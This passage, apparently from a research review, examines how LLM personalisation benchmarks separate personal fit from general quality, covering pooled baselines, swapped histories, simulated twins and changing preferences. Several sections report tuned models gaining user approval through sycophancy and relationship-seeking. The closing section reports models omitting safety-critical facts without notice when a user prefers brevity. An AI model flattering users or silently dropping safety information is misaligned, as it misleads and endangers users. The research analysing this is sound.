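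An AI grader, GPT-5.4, scored the models' style from 1 to 10. Tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46. People gave higher ratings to answers with more of each quality. Multiplying each change by its association with the ratings gives a rough idea of why people liked the tuned models. The tuned models led the other two by about 6.9 points, of which specificity accounts for 2.2, length for 1.9, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These associations may not be causal, but they suggest that about a quarter of the improvement came from sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which may not be good for users in the long run.

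If a benchmark scores only immediate preference, this flattery will count as a success. Personalisation can make the problem worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* found that personalisation increased agreement with the user across 13 recent models, and that having the models review their own answers did not fully correct it. But sycophancy also rose in PRISM-X's pooled model, so measuring it only in the personalised model would overstate the effect of personalisation.

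What people did during the chat was only weakly related to what they said afterwards. Ratings and subscription bids identified the same best model 72% of the time. Behaviour, such as whom a person replied to first or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite only about 30–39% of the time, compared with roughly 25% by chance. The personal model received about 0.1 more messages per conversation than the generic one. The pooled model received no more than the generic one, although people liked it almost as much as the personal model. In a two-minute chat with four models, someone may well write most to the one they want to argue with, so engagement is a poor substitute for asking people which model they prefer.

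### The simulated twins

GPT-4o simulated each participant using their demographic details and their descriptions of themselves and of an ideal AI. In the first version of the experiment, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the second, it held its own conversations on the same broad theme and then ranked the models.

The researchers measured individual agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones average 0. To find a realistic upper limit, they converted each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person had given in that round.

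| Who ranked the models | Correlation with people's overall results | Individual agreement (tau) | Same favourite as the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin that read the participant's conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32% |
| The participant, from their own ratings | – | 0.57 | 69% |

The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 are less impressive than they look because they are based on only four models. A simulator that rated the two tuned models equally good and the other two equally bad would reach about 0.95. The twins that read the real conversations also ranked the pooled model above the personal one, so a researcher relying on them would have concluded that personalisation was slightly harmful.

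The individual results look even weaker when compared with a guess that ignores differences between users. People's overall results imply that predicting the same ranking for every participant, with the personal model first and the prompted model last, would give a tau of about 0.18 and name the right favourite about 31% of the time. The twins that held their own conversations had a lower tau and did about equally well on favourites. Those that read the real conversations did slightly better on tau and clearly better on favourites, so they had picked up something about the individual or the conversation. The comparison favours the guess, however, because it is based on the overall ranking, which would have to be known in advance.

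The ceiling of 0.57 is reasonable for twins that read the same conversations, but probably too strict for the others, because a person who held four new conversations might also rank the models differently. People are also inconsistent over time. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), 2,058 people answered the same survey questions about four weeks apart, and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.61 after adjustment for each question's average. A benchmark should therefore measure people's consistency on the same task and over the same interval that it uses to test the simulator.

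Position bias explains some of the twins' errors. The researchers randomised the order of the models, so each position should have held the favourite 25% of the time. Participants ranked the first model best in 24% of rounds and the last in 29%. The figures were 34% and 15% for twins that read the conversations, and 45% and 7% for twins that held their own conversations. Random ordering cancels this bias across hundreds of rounds but leaves it in each ranking, which helps explain how the twins could be right on average but wrong about individual people. Repeating each ranking in different orders, as the TutorDuel researchers did, would probably have helped.

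The twins also tended to raise stock debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only the real participants raised subjects such as abortion, immigration to Britain or recent news. Conversations varied much less between twins than between participants, and this gap was largest for emotional wellbeing. However, giving a twin the participant's real opening message did not improve its rankings, so the choice of subject was not the main reason for its errors.

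On the grader's 10-point scales, the twins scored 3.4 for sycophancy towards the assistant, compared with 1.2 for people, and 2.3 for natural writing, compared with 7.3. Their manner also affected the models, which were more opinionated, more specific and more sycophantic with twins than with people. When a real user became more flattering, the model's next reply tended to be more flattering too, whereas with a twin it tended to be slightly less flattering. A test of whether flattery builds up over a conversation could therefore give the wrong answer if it used simulated users.

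Other research has found the same gap between groups and individuals. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins answering a questionnaire on quantitative and intuitive skills had nearly the same average scores as the people they represented, but their scores varied less from person to person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) shows why this gap limits their use. The share of statistical uncertainty that twins' answers can remove is at most the square of their correlation with the real answers, so a correlation of 0.1 removes at most 1%. Most of the comparisons in that study contained very little information about individuals.

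### Which results depend on the set-up

The tuned models were small and wrote short answers. A stronger starting model might gain less from general tuning or make better use of a user embedding. The exact gains probably would not carry over, but the case for a pooled baseline does not depend on them.

The evidence that prompting does poorly is much weaker. The researchers used two sizes of Llama for the prompted model, and the larger one scored 6 points lower than the smaller one, whichever text about the user it received. By a rough calculation, the smaller one scored about 58, close to the generic model's 59. The researchers did not test an unprompted version of the larger model, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model. They also did not optimise the prompts. Judging by the ratings that Zhang and colleagues collected, stronger models do not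 obviously solve the problem. PRISM-X therefore shows that these prompts did not help, but not that prompting is generally worse than tuning.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared, and its instructions were simple. The amount of position bias and the choice of subjects may be particular to it, but its difficulty with individuals seems more general. He and colleagues tested newer judges and found that showing them a person's past judgements raised accuracy by an average of only 1.4 points on helpfulness and 2.8 on harmlessness. Simulators trained to imitate individuals might do better, but they would need to pass the same comparison with people's own consistency.

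Two minutes of conversation can show what people like at first, but not whether a personal model becomes more useful over months or whether its users tire of the flattery. The small personalisation gain and the reward for sycophancy therefore reflect first impressions.

Only 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants returned. They resembled the original group in age, sex, education and region, but they may have been more interested in AI than those who did not return. Greater interest in AI would not favour one model over another, because every participant judged all four. But the gain could still be larger or smaller for them than for the others if the two groups differed in how distinctive their tastes were or how carefully they rated answers in 2023.

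## Baselines and scores that separate personalisation from general quality

A personalised method can beat an untuned model just by writing better answers for everyone, because the choices it is trained on reflect what most people like, such as specific detail, as well as individual tastes. Without a comparison model tuned on everyone's pooled choices, PRISM-X would have credited personalisation with the effects of ordinary tuning.

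### The comparisons a score needs

Suppose users compare several systems' answers with those of the same untuned model, and the win rates are as follows.

| System | Win rate | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the untuned model | 50% | The starting point |
| Pooled model with the same training data | 58% | What tuning achieves without knowing the user |
| Personalised method with a stranger's history | 57% | What the method achieves with the wrong person's data |
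| Personalised method with the user's own history | 61% | The result to explain |
| Oracle | 75% | What the language model achieves when it has the user's true preferences |

The personalised method is 11 points above the starting point, but the pooled model achieves 8 of those points without knowing anything about the individual. The personalisation gain is the remaining 3 points. The oracle is 17 points above the pooled model, so the method achieved about 18% of what was reachable:

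share of reachable gain = (personalised − pooled) / (oracle − pooled) = (61 − 58) / (75 − 58) ≈ 18%

Giving the method a stranger's history tests whether its 3-point lead over the pooled model depends on the individual user. If the method had still scored 61%, the lead would have had some other cause, such as extra parameters or a longer prompt. Something similar happened in PersonalLLM, where even examples falsely labelled as liked improved a model's answers. In this example the win rate falls to 57%, so the right history does matter. But the 4-point fall overstates the gain, because 1 point of it comes from the wrong history making the method worse than the pooled model.

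As with PrefDisco's normalised scores, the share should appear alongside the gain in points. If the language model followed preferences so poorly that the oracle reached only 62%, the same 3 points would be 75% of the possible gain. Win rates against a common opponent can also make a difference seem larger than a user would find it. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, win rates of 61% and 58% imply that the personalised answer would beat the pooled one in only 53% of direct comparisons.

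Real people's true preferences are unknown, so a test with people needs a substitute for the oracle. If the task is to predict choices, a benchmark can follow Dong and colleagues and use people's consistency as the ceiling. If the task is to write answers, it can give the model each person's statement of what they want, although people leave many preferences unstated.

### What another user's history changes

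Several researchers have published versions of the swapped-history check. *PRIME* (2025), for example, replaced users' written profiles and personal model weights with those of other users, some more similar to the original user than others, and found that performance fell on every measure.

Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, show how easily such a fall can mislead. They used a LaMP task in which a model sorts a news article into one of 15 categories, given six of the user's earlier articles as history. They also trained a separate model that never received a history. The table gives accuracy averaged over three training runs.

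| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.4% |
| No history, in training or testing | 77.1% |
| A similar user's history | 75.8% |
| No history in testing only | 74.5% |
| A random user's history | 69.2% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered the score by 10.1 points, but training with the user's own history raised it by only 2.3 points over training without one. Most of the 10.1-point drop came from the harm done by the wrong history. Removing the history only at test time lowered the score by 4.8 points, which also overstates its value, because a model that has learned to rely on a history does worse without it than a model that never had one. A fair user-blind baseline therefore has to be trained without histories.

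The wrong history did harm mainly because it covered the wrong subjects. When the model was given only the categories of the six articles, not their text, swapping in a random user's categories reproduced 86% of the fall. The user's real history did only 0.9 points better than artificial histories assembled from other users' articles to match its categories and general content.

The problem was worse with new users. Swapping in a random history still lowered performance by 7.9 points, but the user's own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2). A benchmark that used only the random swap would appear to show strong personalisation for new users, even though the model may have learned nothing distinctive about them.

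News categories are closer to facts than to tastes, and the language model was small, so the exact figures may not apply to preference tests. But the same confusion can arise wherever users ask about different subjects. The ideal stranger would ask about the same subjects as the user but prefer different answers. *Less Is Personal* (2026) partly achieves this by replacing a user's records with other people's records of similar content. A benchmark with simulated users can get closer by keeping a history's prompts and answers and changing only the choices, to match what a user with different weights would choose.

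In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a test of longer conversations, replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of the shift the profile had produced. This suggests that the match between profile and user matters, but that the other 43% of the shift did not depend on it. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, found that a system's design can inflate the effect of shuffling users, and concluded that this check is necessary but not sufficient.

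### Pairs of answers that differ in personal fit

*Personalized RewardBench* is designed to remove general quality from the test. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, which lists the points each person wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to every question, one that covered these points and one that avoided them. A reward model is right if it scores the first answer higher.

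Five annotators shared the task of rating the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers had an answer rewritten when the annotators found it unsatisfactory, which affected 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The table gives the average ratings over all pairs.

| Quality | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.97 | 4.65 |
| Relevance | 4.98 | 4.55 |
| Helpfulness | 4.94 | 4.41 |
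| Coverage of the user's points | 4.89 | 1.46 |

The answers differ far more in personal fit than in anything else. But the preferred answers also score 0.3 to 0.5 points higher on all three measures of general quality, so a model can sometimes pick the right answer based on quality alone.

Gemini 3 Flash achieved the highest accuracy in any of the benchmark's three subject areas, 75.94% on lifestyle questions, and averaged about 75% over all the pairs. The researchers conclude that current reward models struggle with personalisation, but the models in this comparison saw only the question and the answers, with no information about the user. The 75% is therefore a high user-blind baseline. On APM, where every preference is as likely as its opposite, a user-blind model would score 50%.

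The researchers reply that personal wishes partly overlap with general ones. For example, someone with a problem at work may want advice on talking to their supervisor, which most people would consider sensible anyway. The researchers argue that this overlap is limited, because Gemini 3 Flash scores 98–99% as an oracle that can see the user's list of points, more than 20 percentage points above the user-blind models. They attribute this gap to preferences specific to the user.

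They also tested whether writing style reveals which answer is preferred. Simple classifiers that saw only stylistic features such as sentence length or the frequency of common words could tell preferred answers from rejected ones at most 65% of the time. Paraphrasing all the answers changed six reward models' accuracy by about 2 points or less. Style therefore helps identify the preferred answer, but probably doesn't explain most of the 75%.

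The overlap is a plausible explanation, but it means that a model can close about half the gap between chance and the oracle's score without any information about the user. The rest of the gap may not reflect personalisation either. The oracle is given the same list that Gemini used to write the answers, so it only has to check which answer follows that list. Some of the points that reward models miss may be things nearly everyone asking the question would want.

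The benchmark can't separate personalisation from general quality because it has only one question per user and one user per question. No two users disagree about the same pair of answers, so a model could in principle score 100% by learning what people who ask each question typically want. If two users with opposite wishes shared each question, and each answer suited one of them, a model that ignores who is asking would score exactly 50%.

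Reward models did worse when the user's past questions and explanations were simply added to the prompt. They recovered, and often beat their scores without user information, when another model first used this history to predict which points the user would want. But that model had trained on thousands of other people's lists, so it may have learned what people generally want. Giving it another user's history would show how much of the improvement came from personalisation.

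The researchers also checked whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. Each of six reward models picked the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and also guided that model's further training. An AI judge then scored the results against the users' lists. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with success at picking answers and 0.37 with success at training.

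These correlations are higher than those for an older test, PersonalRewardBench, which reached at most 0.14. But with six models, a random ranking would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The benchmark correctly put the reward model that was best for both purposes in first place, but it put the one that was second-best for both in last place.

### Real choices and a strong pooled model

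*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersonalRewardBench, which uses real choices made by 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. It includes only people with at least five comparisons, prompts that GPT-4o-mini considered suitable for personalisation, and pairs of answers on which five AI judges disagreed. Half of the users are reserved for testing. The median Chatbot Arena user supplies only 7 comparisons, and the median PRISM participant supplies 22.

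The paper also introduces a method, SynthesizeMe, in which a language model suggests reasons for a user's choices and keeps those that help predict the user's other choices. It then writes a short persona and selects informative examples from the user's past choices, and an AI judge receives both. The table shows the percentage of test users' choices that each method predicted correctly, with Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model.

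| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge without user information | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| AI judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6 | 55.2 |
| GPO | 56.7 | 56.5 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3 | 64.3 |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7 | 62.7 |

SynthesizeMe improved the AI judge by 8 points on Chatbot Arena and 2 on PRISM. But the pooled reward model, which used no information about individual users, beat both the AI judge with SynthesizeMe and the three earlier personalised methods by at least 6 points on each dataset.

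This comparison is not entirely fair to the personalised methods. The pooled model trained on the full datasets, including data from people with too few comparisons for the other methods to use. Choosing pairs on which AI judges disagreed probably also pushed the judges' accuracy towards 50%.

Adding SynthesizeMe to the pooled model is a better test, because it keeps the underlying model and the source of its training data the same. Accuracy rose by 1.4 points on Chatbot Arena and fell by 1.6 on PRISM, both within the margin of error. The results with a 70-billion-parameter model were similarly close. On this evidence, the written personas and examples added little or nothing to what the pooled model had learned from everyone.

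Ryan and colleagues did find some personal information in the personas. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each persona strongly matched a PRISM participant's description of what they wanted from an AI model. With personas from the largest model, 56% of participants' own personas matched, compared with 46–47% of randomly chosen ones. Much of the personas' content was therefore general enough to fit a stranger.

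### What perfect knowledge of a user might be worth

A method may show a small gain because it learned little or because there was little to learn. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 128,000 votes from the site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, to estimate how much there is to learn.

The public data link few votes to the same voter, so the researchers estimated how tastes vary across the population instead of each person's tastes. They scored every answer based on its accuracy (as rated by an AI judge), the model that wrote it, and 13 features such as length, tables, emoji and links. The weight on each feature depends on the prompt and varies between users. They found the average weights, and the variation around them, that best explained the votes.

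Anonymous votes can reveal that preferences vary between users. Suppose one answer is more accurate than another and wins 73% of the time when neither contains emoji. If nobody cares about emoji, adding them to one answer will not change that win rate. But if half of the users add 2 points to an answer's score for emoji and the other half subtract 2, the more accurate answer will win only 61% of the time, because emoji now decide many votes.

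The same pattern would appear if each person liked emoji on some days and disliked them on others. A system can learn only lasting tastes from past choices, and the data cannot show how much of the variation is lasting. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which could make their estimates of the value of personalisation too high.

The estimates suggest that users' tastes differ strongly. Although the average user slightly likes emoji and tables, 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% prefer answers without tables. To estimate how much catering to these differences would help, the researchers simulated users and selected answers for them from ten models, most released in 2025. The table shows the predicted win rate against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user.

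| How the system chose the answer | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Best for the average user, given the prompt | 54% |
| Best for this user, after learning from 40 choices | 60% |
| Best for this user, with true tastes known | 65% |

The 54% comes from a pooled baseline and the 65% from an oracle, so knowing the user could add up to 11 points. Learning from a user's choices closed 29% of the gap in average score after 10 choices and 58% after 40. PRISM-X found a much smaller advantage over a pooled model, but the method it tested had a median of 19 comparisons per person, and real people judged the results. In the simulation, users' tastes never changed, and the same preference model created the users, chose the answers and scored them.

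Part of the 65% comes from having ten answers to choose from. When all ten came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing for the average user won 56% of the time and choosing for the individual won 61%. A benchmark that lets a personalised method choose from ten answers should therefore let the pooled baseline do the same.

The study also includes a swap test that changes who judges the answer instead of whose history the system receives. The researchers turned simulated users' strongest tastes into instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, such as a request for concise answers. The resulting answers beat ordinary ones 68% of the time for the intended user but only 49% for the average user, and other users did not benefit on average. The improvement was therefore specific to the intended user, at least as measured by the preference model. Its size is less certain, because 42% of it came from links, and the preference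 model scores answers with links higher whether or not the links work.

### Who gains and who loses

An average gain of 3 points over the pooled model could mean that everyone gains 3 points, or that 80% of users gain 6 and the other 20% lose 9. A benchmark should therefore report the spread of gains across users and the share of users whom personalisation makes worse off.

Users with unusual tastes have the most to gain from personalisation, but some methods serve them worse than a pooled model does. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on a version of PersonalLLM, treating the 15% of users with the least common preferences as the minority. The table gives accuracy in per cent. P-RLHF gives each user an embedding, as PRISM-X's personal model does. The paper's own method, also called PAFO, trains specialists for majority and minority users, then teaches a single model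 to reproduce the specialists' judgements.

| Reward model | All users | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 83.2 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
| VPL | 81.3 | 86.7 | 50.3 |
| GPO | 80.6 | 88.8 | 34.0 |
| P-RLHF | 86.5 | 89.3 | 70.3 |
| PAFO | 88.7 | 91.1 | 75.0 |

GPO's overall accuracy is less than 3 points below the pooled model's. It is slightly more accurate than the pooled model for the majority but 23 points less accurate for the minority, where reversing all its predictions would almost double its accuracy. PAFO is the most accurate for both groups, but its accuracy for the minority is still well below the 87% that its own minority specialist reached.

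Zhao and colleagues also measured how much prediction accuracy rises as a user's preferences become more widely shared, by fitting a line across users. The slope was 0.77 for the pooled model, 0.80 for GPO and 0.42 for PAFO. A slope of zero would mean that people with rare tastes get predictions as accurate as everyone else's.

Measuring how much a method benefits each user takes many judgements per user, because chance alone can make the benefits look uneven. Romanova and colleagues found that a tenth of their users accounted for 51% of the total effect of swapping histories, but this is weak evidence that history matters only to a few people. Each user had only about five test articles, and when the researchers redistributed the results at random, as if the effect were the same for everyone, the inequality was almost identical (0.758 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.761 in the real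 data).

Chance also inflates the share of users who appear worse off. Suppose a personalised method is truly 3 percentage points more accurate than the pooled model for every user, each user supplies 50 comparisons, and their predictions differ on a fifth of those comparisons. About a quarter of users would still appear worse off.

A benchmark can use the same kind of random redistribution to estimate how much spread to expect from chance, and report how far the observed spread exceeds it. It can also report results by user group, since these are much more reliable than results for individuals. Researchers should choose the groups before they see the results, for example by how often people agree with the majority. How people give feedback may matter too, since results in *UXBench Pro* varied about six times as much between users with different feedback habits as between work and everyday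 tasks.

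## Preferences that change, and personal details that should be left unused

Scoring an assistant on how well it matches a user's profile works only if the profile is up to date and relevant to the request. Suppose a user tells an assistant that she cycles to work every day, then mentions a few months later that she has broken her leg. If she asks for a commuting plan, one built around cycle routes would match her profile but be no use to her. If she asks for a poem for her uncle's birthday, the assistant should leave out her commute. A benchmark whose preferences never change and always apply cannot test whether an assistant handles either request well.

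### Announced and implied changes

Some users announce a change, for example by saying they want short answers from now on. Others only mention an event, such as a broken leg, and the assistant has to work out how it affects what they want.

Announced changes are easier to test because the right answer follows from what the user said. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for assistants' memory, the assistant follows the old preference, and the user runs into a consequence and then states a new rule. Every memory system receives the same transcript of this exchange at the same point, so their later behaviour can be compared.

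A model can return to a user's old preference even after the user has announced a change. In *When Context Changes* (2026), users switched their preferred learning style, and a later message mentioned the old style as a past preference. Moving that message closer to the question raised the share of answers giving the old style from 14.8% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. GPT-4o did not give the old style in either condition.

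Memory systems can make an assistant worse at handling changed preferences. *TEPA* (2026) tested a memory that adds new entries without removing old ones. After users completely reversed their preferences, the assistant succeeded 13.8% of the time with this memory and 83.7% of the time with no long-term memory. The old entries were still on topic, so searches of the memory kept returning them. A test of changing preferences therefore needs a baseline without memory.

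*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests implied changes with 400 scenarios, including one about a cyclist with a broken leg. In each scenario, one conversation establishes a fact about the user and a later one undermines it without saying so. Both are placed among up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated chat. The model then receives three separate requests. One is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. Another is a misleading request that assumes it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request that mentions neither conversation, such as a request for this week's commuting plan. The table shows the percentage of answers that took account of the change.

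| System | Direct question | Misleading request | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81 | 22 | 63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59 | 4 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 2 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90 | 77 | 38 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro usually recognised the change when asked about it, but it seldom challenged a user who assumed the old fact was still true. When asked directly, it scored 92% if both conversations concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, but 69% if a change in one fact had to carry over to a different one, as with an injury and a commute.

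CUPMem, the paper's own memory system, keeps, replaces or retires related memories when new information arrives, instead of leaving the model to reconcile them later. This greatly improved GPT-4o-mini's answers to the first two kinds of request. But something has changed in every STALE scenario, so a system that treated every old memory as outdated could also do well. Adding scenarios in which the old fact still holds would reveal this flaw.

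A preference can also lapse for a while without changing. The cyclist may still love cycling and want routes again in three months. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tests short-term preferences that expire. The best system still relied on the outdated preference 25.7% of the time, and the worst 51.4%. A benchmark could also check whether the assistant suggests cycling again once the leg has healed.

When the evidence is unclear, the best response may be to ask. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes established, uncertain and revised preferences, and calls for the assistant to match its strategy to each. The assistant can act on a preference, ask for one, check that an old one still holds, hedge, or change course. A benchmark that scores only the final recommendation gives an assistant no credit for asking the cyclist whether she can ride yet.

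### Changes that people cannot agree on

*HORIZONBENCH* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users over six months each. Life events change some of the users' preferences, which the users never restate. Each of the 4,245 multiple-choice questions offers five replies, and where a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 25 models, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

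When a user's preference had changed, about 38% of the models' wrong answers were the outdated reply, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies. With a shorter history, the share rose to 48%, which suggests that the models were not simply losing track of a long conversation.

But failing to update explains little of the low scores, since the models averaged 26.0% correct when the preference had changed and only 28.9% when it had not. The selection of questions probably matters more. Li and colleagues kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without seeing the history. This removed questions that a model would guess right without the history, so a model that ignores the history will tend to score well below 20%. When they required only three of the five models to fail, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points.

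People also found the questions hard, and the majority verdict of three annotators was right only 56–64% of the time. In one example, a restaurant owner likes stories and imagery when she needs emotional support. After a fire, a heritage award and the start of her campaign for city council, her preference changes to step-by-step plans. Someone in her position could easily still like stories, and the reply marked as a step-by-step plan is mostly an image of the Liberty Bell and a one-line mantra. The answer key is correct by construction, because the program that generated the user also chose her new preference, but even a careful reader could not be sure of the answer.

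### What the framing of a test does to its score

People do far better than models when an event clearly implies a change. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026) summarises a study that tested nine models on 27,720 items. The models were nearly perfect when users announced a change, but scored between 2.2% and 13.3% when an event implied it. People scored 93.3% on the implied changes. On the least ambiguous items, people scored 90.0% and the models 2.2%. An AI model writes Barlark's articles, so the details deserve some caution, but the gap is far too large to come from a few disputed items.

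The models also scored significantly below chance, so they were consistently choosing the old preference rather than guessing. History length was not the cause, and more time to reason did not solve the problem. Some models correctly worked out in their written reasoning what the event meant for the user but were no more likely to act on it. STALE shows a similar gap between recognising a change and using it.

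The largest effect came from framing the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, which raised accuracy on implied changes by 52 points. This may be because a test question makes the user's first statement look like the rule to apply, whereas in a conversation it is one of many things the user has said. But the conversational framing also made the models override preferences that users had stated explicitly.

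Much of the improvement may therefore come from revising preferences more readily rather than from judging better when to revise them. A test can separate the two by including events that don't change the preference. All the figures in this example except the 52-point rise are invented.

| Framing | Revises when the preference has changed | Keeps it when nothing has changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
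| Evaluation | 10% | 98% | 54% |
| Conversation | 62% | 60% | 61% |

A benchmark containing only changed preferences would show an improvement of 52 points. The improvement is 7 points when the benchmark contains equal numbers of both kinds of item.

The framing effect also means that a benchmark score depends on the prompt's wording as well as the model. Two benchmarks can score the same model differently because one reads like an exam and the other like a chat. HORIZONBENCH prompts models to choose the reply that best fits the user's preferences, so its scores may understate how well the same models would do in conversation. The effect is also much larger than the gains from personalisation described in earlier sections, many of which were under 10 points. Researchers should therefore test every method under several framings, including one close to ordinary use, and report whether the ranking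 of methods stays the same. If the ranking changes, the benchmark cannot support a general claim that one method is better.

### When a preference has no bearing on the request

A preference can be current and still be irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to use too much of what they know about a user. Many benchmarks cannot detect this. *BenchPreS* (2026) points out that LaMP and PrefEval test only whether a model applies preferences, so they would not penalise a model that applied all of them all the time. In BenchPreS, an average of 1.7 preferences suit each situation and 3.3 do not.

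*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. The memory system retrieves the preference because it and the request both concern audio, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. A model with no information about the user would probably have given a better answer.

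The RPEval benchmark has a test set of 953 pairs of preferences and requests. For each pair, the right treatment is to ignore the preference, let it support the answer alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. Comparing the right treatment with what the assistant did gives three kinds of error.

| What the answer contains | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
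| General suggestions only | Correct | Under-personalisation | Under-personalisation |
| Both kinds of suggestion | Redundant information | Correct | Redundant information |
| Personal suggestions only | Filter bubble | Filter bubble | Correct |

Two further errors concern the answer itself, which may contain impractical suggestions, like the fast tracks for sleep, or be repetitive, for example by restating the user's preferences. An AI judge rates the severity of each of the five errors from 0 to 5 and then gives an overall rating. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two annotators (weighted kappa of 0.87), although the annotators followed the judge's guidelines.

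RPEval also has a multiple-choice version, in which the model only has to classify how a preference applies. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last two columns cover requests that come with several preferences.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | Each of several preferences | All of them at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 | 93 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 | 56 | 6 |
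| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 | 49 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 | 39 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 | 39 | 6 |

Every model was worse than people at recognising when to ignore a preference, even though its instructions were to judge whether each memory applied. The last column exaggerates the difference because errors compound across preferences. An accuracy of 93% on individual preferences gives about a 70% chance of getting five independent ones all right, while an accuracy of 56% gives about a 6% chance.

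Feng and colleagues' results from four models do not establish their conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 scored below GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest of all. None of the four is recent, and newer models may do better.

Reminding the model to judge whether memories applied did not help. On RPEval, the average severity was 3.5 with an ordinary prompt and 3.6 with the reminder. On a set of failures from a commercial assistant, the reminder raised it from 1.9 to 3.3, perhaps by drawing attention to the memories. The researchers' own method, RP-Reasoner, lowered the average to 2.5 on RPEval and 1.1 on the commercial set. It lists several things the user might mean and predicts how the user would have worded each one. Somebody who wanted rhythmic music at bedtime would probably have mentioned the rhythm, so its absence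 from the request counts against that reading.

Answer keys for restraint can also be debatable. In *HabitusMem* (2026), a user says she has got into jasmine tea, and later buys some as a gift for her sister. When she asks what to buy for herself, the key's answer is something completely new. But she has said she likes jasmine tea, and buying it for somebody else does not change that. As with implied changes, a benchmark should have people answer such items without seeing the key and drop those on which they disagree.

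### What following a preference can cost

Even a relevant preference can make an answer worse. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, tested this with PERG, which adds user preferences to multiple-choice questions from standard tests of knowledge and common sense. A user might want concise answers or practical examples, but the correct option stays the same. The main measure is the breakage rate:

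breakage rate = right answers that become wrong with the preference / right answers without it

The rate was 5% for GPT-4.1, 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Mistral-7B. Adding irrelevant preferences made most models worse at following the relevant one, but it had little effect on breakage except in one model.

Breakage overstates the loss of accuracy because it ignores wrong answers that become right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. With a preference in the prompt, it gets four of those wrong and four others right. Its breakage rate is 5%, but its accuracy is still 80%. Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-4.1. PERG reports that, of the questions GPT-4.1 answered correctly with or without a preference, more than 8% were right in only one of the two conditions. GPT-4.1's breakage rate was 5%, so at least three answers must have become right for every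 five that became wrong, leaving a net loss of under 2% of its original right answers. Running the test twice without any preference would show how many answers change by chance alone.

Checking factual accuracy also misses harmful omissions. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested for these with 100 everyday decisions. One AI model wrote the decisions, another checked them, and Cahyono then reviewed them. Each decision comes with a list of facts that the user needs to stay safe or choose well. In one scenario, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. An answer that recommends a spot under an awning can be accurate and still omit the danger of carbon monoxide.

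Adding a stored note that the user "prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers missing at least one critical fact from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Depending on the model, 78–96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The preference for short answers did not require these omissions, since one 23-word answer from Gemini included a generator safety warning.

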